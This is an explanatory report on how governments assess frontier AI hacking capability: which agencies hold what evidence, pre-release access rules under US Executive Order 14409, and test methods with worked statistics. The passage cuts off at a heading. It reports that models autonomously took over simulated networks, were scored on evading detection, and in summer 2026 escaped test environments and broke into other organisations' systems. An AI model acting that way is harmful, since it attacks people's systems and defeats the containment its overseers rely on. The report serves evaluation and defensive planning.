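# How governments assess AI hacking capability and plan for threats that change quickly

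## What governments need to know about AI hacking, and which agencies find out

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can now find software flaws, write code that exploits them, and carry a break-in through to its goal. Governments try to measure this ability because it affects which of their own networks are at risk, what they should tell the companies that run banks and power grids, and how quickly everyone has to fix flaws. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). A day later, three US agencies confirmed that AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now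 in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to the payments-industry news site The Paypers.

An official could not tell from either announcement whether anyone was about to break into a particular ministry or hospital. Working that out takes several more kinds of evidence, and different agencies hold them.

### From a flaw to a patch

Suppose a town council takes payments through a website that runs on a commercial product thousands of other organisations also use. Under some conditions, the product fails to check whether a person requesting an administrator's page is an administrator. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The flaw is a zero-day until the product's maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows about it.

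Whoever finds the flaw still has to turn it into an exploit, which is code or a procedure that works against a live server. If an attacker uses the exploit to get into the council's server, that is an intrusion. The attacker probably wants something other than the payments page, so they move from machine to machine until they reach the payroll records or the backups. At some point the maker learns of the flaw and publishes a corrected version, called a patch, which protects the council only once someone installs it. Delay is dangerous because the patch also gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), warned that attackers with AI tools can exploit a newly published vulnerability within hours.

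The step from finding a vulnerability to building a working exploit is easy to underestimate. In 2025 testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. At first they thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After further work, they built an exploit that succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

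AI models have also differed in whether they can turn a flaw into a working exploit. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (April 2026) repeated the AI company Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. In the agency's view, other frontier models could find vulnerabilities but could not yet automate the exploit. The term "hacking capability" therefore covers how well a model, with its tools, can find flaws, write exploits and carry an intrusion through to its goal.

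### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When officials ask how dangerous a model is, they usually want to know what the model can do in a test, who can use it, who would use it to attack, and how well the likely targets are defended.

Test results depend on the conditions the tester sets. UK AISI does much of its work on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier models, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. Eight months later the two Astra models finished a much harder range in every completed run.

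For that test, though, UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit what users can get a model to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that no human defenders watched the network and that a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The result could also be too low, because it might have improved with a bigger budget or a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

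Who can use a model depends largely on how its maker releases it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can keep safeguards on, watch for abuse and cut off customers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker can neither withdraw it nor enforce safeguards. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, nonetheless expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Capability can also spread by copying. According to NSA's *News & Highlights*, the US government accused China-based companies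 in September 2026 of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of US ones.

To learn which people with access to a model would use it in an attack, and against whom, governments need intelligence on particular groups and reports from victims, and this evidence arrives late. In mid-April 2026 CSA Singapore saw no indication that anyone was misusing the new capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* reports that by 13 November the FBI was warning that various malicious actors had been using ARTEX, a publicly available framework in which AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems, since at least August. Even then, investigators could often identify the tool but not the attacker. The European Commission confirmed that an AI-generated campaign had hit its systems in October but declined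 to attribute it. The British government had not named whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) describes that attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

Governments also need to know how well networks are defended, because a strong model may fail against alert staff and a mediocre one may get into a server that nobody has patched for a year. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen since September 2026 exploited old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Haigh warned against reading the Astra result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation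 or evade a capable security team. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own.

A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they can do, what they want and which systems they could reach. Anyone who writes one from a single kind of evidence will get it wrong, as an example from autumn 2026 shows. The NCSC judged that ARTEX and similar tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary tools did not, so someone looking only at test scores would not have worried about them. Yet according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), Politico reported that ARTEX was behind the attack that led the Commission to take several applications offline. ARTEX was a threat because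 anyone could download it, several groups wanted to, and enough systems had vulnerabilities it could find.

The alarming evidence about Astra is its test result. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes UK AISI's researchers, who acknowledged that an attacker would still have to get past the released model's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the target, and avoid or outpace its security team. But an agency that relied on incident reports alone would learn of Astra's level of skill only after attackers had it.

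Keeping the questions apart also makes it easier to see what would change the answer. "Criminals will not have an open-weight model as capable as Astra before mid-2027" is a planning assumption, a statement about the threat that a plan depends on and that could turn out false. The release of an open-weight model that completes a named range could serve as a trigger, an observable event chosen beforehand that sets off a named action or a revision of the plan. That release would change who can use the capability but not the state of the defences.

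### Who finds out what

The table lists the main bodies. The US entries draw on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) shows where the Canadian, Australian and New Zealand centres sit within government. The cyber agencies of those three countries, the US and the UK issued it together.

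| Body | Where it sits | Its part in this work |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War | Gathers signals intelligence; oversees the security of classified and military networks |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Defends most civilian federal networks; coordinates risk assessment for 16 critical-infrastructure sectors |
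| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Coordinates cyber policy across agencies |
| UK AISI | UK government | Tests models, often before launch |
| NCSC | GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency | Defends the UK online, publishes guidance, helps victims |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | National cyber defence and advice |
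| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | National cyber defence and advice |
| NCSC New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau | National cyber defence and advice |
| CSA Singapore | Singapore government | National cyber defence and advice |
| CERT-EU | EU institutions | Detects attacks on EU bodies and warns them |

The American arrangement involves the most agencies. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, complained in October 2025 that there had been "no single coordinating authority" for cyber. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 spread the work further. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The NSA develops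 the underlying benchmark with CISA and the Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy six months earlier. CAISI's parent body received only a consulting role, although it already had testing agreements with the frontier developers. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating. Horizon expected the organizations involved to keep changing.

Authority over networks is more clearly divided. The NSA advises the operators of national security systems. On 2 December, it told them to upgrade their encryption and isolate whatever they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and one of its senior officials said at the conference FedTech covered that these directives serve as signals to everyone else. But CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year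 to June 2026 and was on its third acting director. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview while CISA reportedly had no access to it. If those reports were right, the agency responsible for civilian defence had to rely on others' assessments of what the model could do.

Other parts of the US government hold the evidence about attackers. The FBI investigates intrusions, and the Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI. *After Mythos*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed that the Director's office combine classified threat intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and evaluations, and pass the result to CISA and other defenders. The proposal addresses a gap, because separate departments otherwise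 hold the test results and the intelligence about attackers.

Britain has fewer agencies to coordinate. UK AISI tests the models, and the NCSC works out what the results mean for organisations defending themselves. The two work closely together. The NCSC helped review the security design of the range that the Astra models beat, and published its own interpretation alongside the result. In an open letter, UK ministers told business leaders that UK AISI is the most advanced capability any government has for understanding frontier systems. That is their own estimate, but few governments have anything comparable.

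Smaller countries often rely on others' findings. New Zealand's April guidance was based on Anthropic's account of its own model, and Singapore's advisory, a week earlier, described what frontier models can "reportedly" do. Australia and Canada have AI safety institutes with partnership agreements with UK AISI, which should give them a closer view. CERT-EU learned about ARTEX from activity against the bodies it protects, so it knew a good deal about how attackers were using the tool, which a laboratory test would not have shown. What the UK and US governments choose to publish matters a great deal to all of them.

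Some of these defenders belong to organisations that also break into foreign networks. General Joshua Rudd directs the NSA and commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. GCHQ operates the UK's National Cyber Force jointly with the Ministry of Defence. Canadian law has allowed the Communications Security Establishment to carry out active cyber operations abroad since 2019, and the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges offensive operations. CISA, CAISI, UK AISI, CSA Singapore and CERT-EU instead defend, test or advise. An agency with an offensive arm can use the same zero-days that its defensive staff want fixed, and anyone relying on its public assessments should keep that in mind.

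### Main events, November 2025 to December 2026

- 13 November 2025: Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude model for most of the hands-on work.
- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, UK AISI reports.
- June 2026: The White House issues Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary sharing of models with the government before release.
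- 22 June 2026: The Five Eyes cyber agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra has reached "Critical", the cyber level in its own framework that covers autonomous attacks on hardened targets.
- 22 October 2026: The European Commission detects the AI-generated campaign against its systems, which it confirms publicly on 19 November.
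- 1 December 2026: UK AISI publishes the Astra results.
- 2 December 2026: The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issue their joint statement on AI and cryptography.

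## Getting access to a model in time to test it

UK AISI could test the Astra models without their safeguards only because OpenAI cooperated. No British or American law requires a developer to give government testers an unreleased model, so testers depend on what each company agrees to provide and on getting it early enough to warn anyone. In the United States, the main terms of access come from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

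### What section 3 of the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmarks and a framework for getting access to models.

The agencies must build the benchmarks and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which advises on the design of the benchmarks.

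Read literally, "such a determination" means the choice of threshold, but commentators take it to include the decision on each model too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on this broader reading, one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and agencies make the final decision. Secret criteria raise a different concern for developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's reading of the order, points out that a company may not know beforehand whether its model qualifies. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which guarantees developers very little.

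Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The developer and the government can also jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model before its wider release.

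The 30 days apply to covered models, but the NSA presumably has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order does not specify what access the NSA gets for these tests. If the tests happen within the 30 days, they use up part of that time.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute anyway. But 3(c) applies only to section 3 and does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term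 default.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) and *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) both conclude that the scheme is voluntary in name only. This seems right as a description of the incentives, but a developer can still legally refuse to hand over a model. An agency whose plans depend on always getting one should write down that assumption.

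### Thirty days before which release?

Under the order, the 30 days end when developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". In much of the press coverage, they end at public release. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), for example, described a review 30 days before "a full public release".

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partner banks and software companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October. Under the order's text, government access can begin on 2 August. Under the press version, it would begin on 1 September, the same day the partners get the model, so the government would have no head start on them. The two versions give the same start date only if the developer skips the partner stage.

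The order's version gives testers more warning before the public release, here 60 days instead of 30. But it also gives them an earlier deadline for influencing the partner release, including which safeguards to fix first. The order does not specify whether access continues between the two releases, or address the period when the developer's own staff are using the model.

The framework asks for "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offers a week has complied. The 30-day limit was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

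### What is known of the August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the rules the next day with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were told about that meeting.

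*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the most detail on the framework. It covers closed US models whose hacking ability is state of the art on benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be subject to it, but Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Ramkumar's sources expected developers and officials to disagree about what counts as state of the art. If the term has its usual meaning, the threshold will also keep rising, so a model could be dangerous to most hospitals and still fall outside the framework because a rival's model is better.

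The US framework exempts open-weight models from testing before release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that this includes Chinese models, which Washington would have had little chance of seeing early. The exemption matters more for American developers, who could have been asked for early access. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The defence of the exemption is that open models have usually trailed closed ones by some months, so tests of closed models give advance notice, but this works only while the gap lasts. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that officials might review exempt models later if their abilities jump.

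OpenAI is the only developer known to have taken part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who participated, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That uncertainty is serious for UK AISI, which has depended on American developers for its most important tests.

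The NSA wants more than the framework offers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He did not confirm that the pre-release arrangement was running or that any company had used it. Access might mean using a service the company hosts, installing the model in a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. With a hosted service, the company keeps its weights but could see what the NSA asks the model, so the NSA could not use sensitive test material. Installing the model on government systems keeps the questions private but makes the government responsible for protecting the weights.

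Kosiba was also talking about acquiring models for the NSA's own work, so the agency wants to use models as well as examine them. Whether it may do both during the 30 days depends on the order's conditions on "use", which are unpublished.

Since October, the main changes have been proposals and commitments around the framework. On 10 November, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would make testing compulsory. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days from early October to report on what role the government should play, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors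 by the end of the year to monitor model safety. These auditors may learn a lot about a model, but the White House's description includes no provision for sharing their findings, or the model, with government testers.

### Three routes to a model

| Route | Safeguards | Time | Tools and earlier versions | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement (CAISI, UK AISI, the US framework) | Often reduced or off | Before release, for as long as the developer allows | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer refuses, delivers late or limits the tests |
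| Legal power (European Commission) | Depends on what the Commission demands | Set in the Commission's request, probably after release | Interfaces, source code and documents | The procedure takes too long, or the developer keeps the model out of the EU |
| Testing after release | On for closed models; removable from open-weight ones | No limit | The tester's own tools; the released version only | Attackers can start on the same day |

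CAISI's agreements show what the voluntary route can provide. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the guardrails stripped back, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft has a similar agreement with UK AISI. The new American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. (CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". The older name is used here.)

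Testers need a version without safeguards to measure capability, because when a model refuses a task, they learn little about whether it could have done it. They also need the release version, since that is what most attackers will face. Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, would let testers prepare and see how fast its skills were growing. Executive Order 14409 does not mention checkpoints, but its provision for models "under development" could be a basis for requesting them.

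Even a generous access agreement can fail if the agency has too few people to do the testing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that CAISI had far less staff and computing power than the companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). An agency in that position may receive a model for a month but have the capacity for only a week of serious testing.

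The European Commission can compel developers to give it access to general-purpose AI models, and has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

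These powers are better suited to investigating a model than to testing it before launch. The Commission must first consult the board of national representatives, and it can evaluate a model only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Act also regulates models that developers place on the EU market and sets aside no time for testing before then. A company could lawfully launch a model in the United States first, and attackers there could use it against European networks while the Commission waited. The wording on technical means seems broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, but it does not mention one.

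The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is closer to a pre-release test with legal force. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days and could get another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency could lose its power to require changes before release if it can't finish testing in time.

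Governments can test most foreign and open-weight models only after release. Testers of a closed foreign model get the same access as any customer, with safeguards in place, and the developer may notice and block them. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is technically the easiest to study because testers can run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards, modify it and take as long as they like. Everyone else can do the same, so the results come too late to prepare defenders for that model, but they can still correct a forecast about the next one. CAISI also tests American models after release, and it should, because better scaffolds keep appearing and can make last month's result too low.

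### When a company and a government fall out

Voluntary access depends on goodwill, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a disagreement unrelated to testing can threaten that goodwill. Anthropic wanted limits on how the military used its AI tools. Since February 2026 the administration has fought in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers the government considers a danger to its own systems. In the spring, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to put their models on classified networks.

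Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was not about testing, and the government seems to have kept its access to the company's models. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI predated the dispute, and because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, Anthropic could keep working with it during the dispute. The NSA was also reportedly using Mythos Preview in April.

Section 3 weakened that separation by giving the leading role to the NSA, which is part of the department Anthropic is fighting in court. The NSA shares its director with Cyber Command, and the two have a joint task force on putting commercial models on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A company that objects to some military uses of its model has reason to hesitate before giving the NSA an unreleased version. The department might also refuse to install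 a supposedly risky supplier's software on the classified systems where the benchmarks run. If either refused, the NSA could not assess models from one of the three developers most likely to build a covered model.

An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the testing agreement separate from any purchase and promising in writing not to use the model operationally during the test. It also helps if a second agency has its own agreement. CAISI is the natural candidate, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models, so the company now has a grievance against that department as well.

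### Thirty days, and ten

The order does not specify how to divide the time. The calendar below is one workable plan for a single model and a team that already has a cyber range. It ends when trusted partners receive the model.

| Work | With 30 days | With 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Days 1–5: install the model, isolate the network, assess the risks, check the range with an older model | Days 1–3: the same, without the check |
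| Runs | Days 6–18: short tests, then two ranges with two scaffolds; safeguards tested separately | Days 4–7: short tests, then fewer attempts on the ranges; no safeguard tests |
| Analysis | Days 19–24: read the logs, repeat doubtful runs, agree a judgement | Days 8–9: read the logs of successful runs, write a provisional judgement |
| Warning defenders | Days 25–30: brief agencies, software makers and operators of critical systems | Day 10: brief other agencies |

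Set-up time shrinks least because most of it stays the same however short the test is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary practices to prevent a repeat. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include single-use infrastructure, strict limits on network connections and a structured risk assessment, and no run starts until leaders are satisfied. A tester that skips these steps to save two days could cause another such break-in.

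The loss of run time is easier to see with numbers. Assume the team can complete four range attempts a day. Thirteen days give 52 attempts, or 13 for each combination of range and scaffold, while four days give 16, or four for each. Now take a model that succeeds on three attempts in ten, which was Mythos Preview's rate on UK AISI's earlier range. The chance that it fails all four attempts is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the team would miss the ability altogether roughly one time in four. With 13 attempts the chance is about 1%. Dropping the second scaffold would allow eight attempts at each range and cut the chance of a miss to about 6%, but the team would then have no idea whether a better scaffold would have made the model more successful. (Short tests would eat into these totals, so the real figures would be somewhat worse.)

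Shorter analysis can be just as misleading. On a ten-day schedule, CAISI's testers might well have stopped at their first conclusion, that ChatGPT Agent's flaws were useless to an attacker. Ten days also leaves testers little time to find a mistake in the range, like the misconfiguration in UK AISI's Astra test.

The time for warnings shrinks most sharply, from six days to one. A software maker that learns on day 10 about a zero-day in its product has almost no chance of shipping a patch before the partners get the model. Even with 30 days, the nondisclosure terms could prevent testers from telling the software maker anything, so an agency should decide before day 1 who may receive a warning and how much detail it may include.

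If a developer will give only ten days of access, an earlier checkpoint, even a weaker one, is the most useful thing to ask for, because the team can use it to finish set-up and check the range before the ten days begin. That would free about two days for runs or warnings. The team should also report its result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, list the tests it dropped, and arrange to keep access after the partner release so that it can run them.

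## Testing how well a model can hack

Testers can give a model anything from a short puzzle to a simulated company network that it has to take over. Realistic tests reveal more about real attacks, but they take months to build and hours to run, so they produce fewer results than short tests. Officials often see only the headline score, so they need to know which kind of test produced it.

### Short tasks and time horizons

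The simplest tests imitate capture-the-flag contests, in which security specialists compete to solve self-contained hacking puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, called the flag, and finding it solves the puzzle. Nobody has to judge the answer, so testers can easily run many tasks and compare models on the same set.

Models have been good at hacking contests for some time. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite contests. In one of the hardest events of that year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. But a contest player knows that a solution exists and that no security team is watching. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute moved on to building its own networks because the contest puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity,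 and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

Short tasks are most useful when testers group them by skill. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, scores three skills separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on avoiding detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94%, 85% and 51%. An overall average would have hidden that Astra had hardly improved at avoiding detection. Because Astra scored 100% on the other two skills, those tasks can't measure any further progress in them.

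Testers can combine results from many short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. They estimate this time for each task, run the model on all of them, plot its success rate against task length, and find the length at which the rate drops to the chosen level. For example, if a model solves 95% of tasks that take an expert half an hour, 80% of two-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is two hours and its 50% horizon is between two and eight hours.

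The two hours are how long a person would need for the task. The model may need ten minutes or a day, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for two hours. UK AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. It uses them to follow a trend.

UK AISI's own estimates use an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. CyberScoop reported that the estimates are based on a fairly small number of models, and that the hardest tasks have the least human data for comparison. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the strongest models. In May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had begun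 to exceed what the test suite could measure, with scores near 100%. When a model solves almost every task, its success rate never drops to 80% within the suite, so testers have to guess where it would.

### Exploit-writing benchmarks

In exploit-writing benchmarks, a model is typically given real software with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit, which testers can check by running it. These benchmarks cover the step that CAISI's testers underestimated with ChatGPT Agent, and they use the kind of code that organisations depend on.

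The flaws are usually old, though, and the model may have read about them during training. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym. The lower score on the rebuilt version could mean that the model had already seen something about the older flaws or that the newer ones were harder, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

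The 39% matters more to defenders, because many organisations have not yet patched flaws that recent. It is still a concern, since an attacker needs only one exploit that works on the target. These benchmarks don't test whether a model could find the flaw unaided, or what it would do once inside a network.

### Cyber ranges

A range tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack. UK AISI's ranges are networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a sequence of steps. The model has to work out what to do next, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes, sometimes over tens of hours.

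As of July 2026, the attacker in these ranges started with access to the network, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a real company from outside. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model did not need to avoid detection. Because each range is expensive to build, testers have detailed results for only two or three networks and no direct evidence of how a model would perform on others.

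### Studies of how much a model helps a person

Most attackers will work with a model and correct it when it goes wrong. To measure how much it helps them, researchers can randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups, give both groups the same hacking task, and let only one group use the model. The difference in success or speed is called the model's "uplift".

This test is the closest to how attackers would use a model, but there seems to be very little published evidence of this kind for hacking. UK AISI did not measure it for the Astra models. In a related exercise it published, staff used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own cloud systems. UK AISI found that the methods requiring more human effort gave more conclusive and useful results. The exercise was a case study with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the models added to what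 skilled staff would have found without them.

Uplift studies have their own problems. They test volunteers rather than criminals, and the result depends on which tools the comparison group is allowed to use. Recruiting people and running the study can take so long that a stronger model is released before the results are published.

A range result can partly fill the gap. If a model completes an attack when given only an objective, a beginner with the same access could presumably start that attack as well as an expert could. The result doesn't show how much more an expert could achieve with the same model.

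### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

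Ten attempts are too few to conclude from the May result that the true success rate doubled in one month. A model with a 45% chance of success on each run could easily finish three runs out of ten one week and six the next.

A confidence interval shows how much room chance leaves. The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the textbook formula does. For *x* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

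(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 3 successes in 10, the midpoint is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.356 and the margin is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap from about 31% to 60%.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is also useful. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. Testers would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

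The newer checkpoint was probably better. The best evidence is that it completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Officials briefing ministers in May could fairly have said that the model had improved but that the size of the improvement was unknown.

For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. An attacker who can try five times, with a 30% chance each time, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). With a 60% chance each time, that rises to 99%. These figures assume that failed attempts don't alert anyone or change the odds, which is reasonable on an undefended range but much less so on a network with an attentive security team.

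Testers can vary the number of runs per test. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. An agency with four days for testing could use this approach to avoid spending two of them on tasks the model always solves.

### Zero Energy

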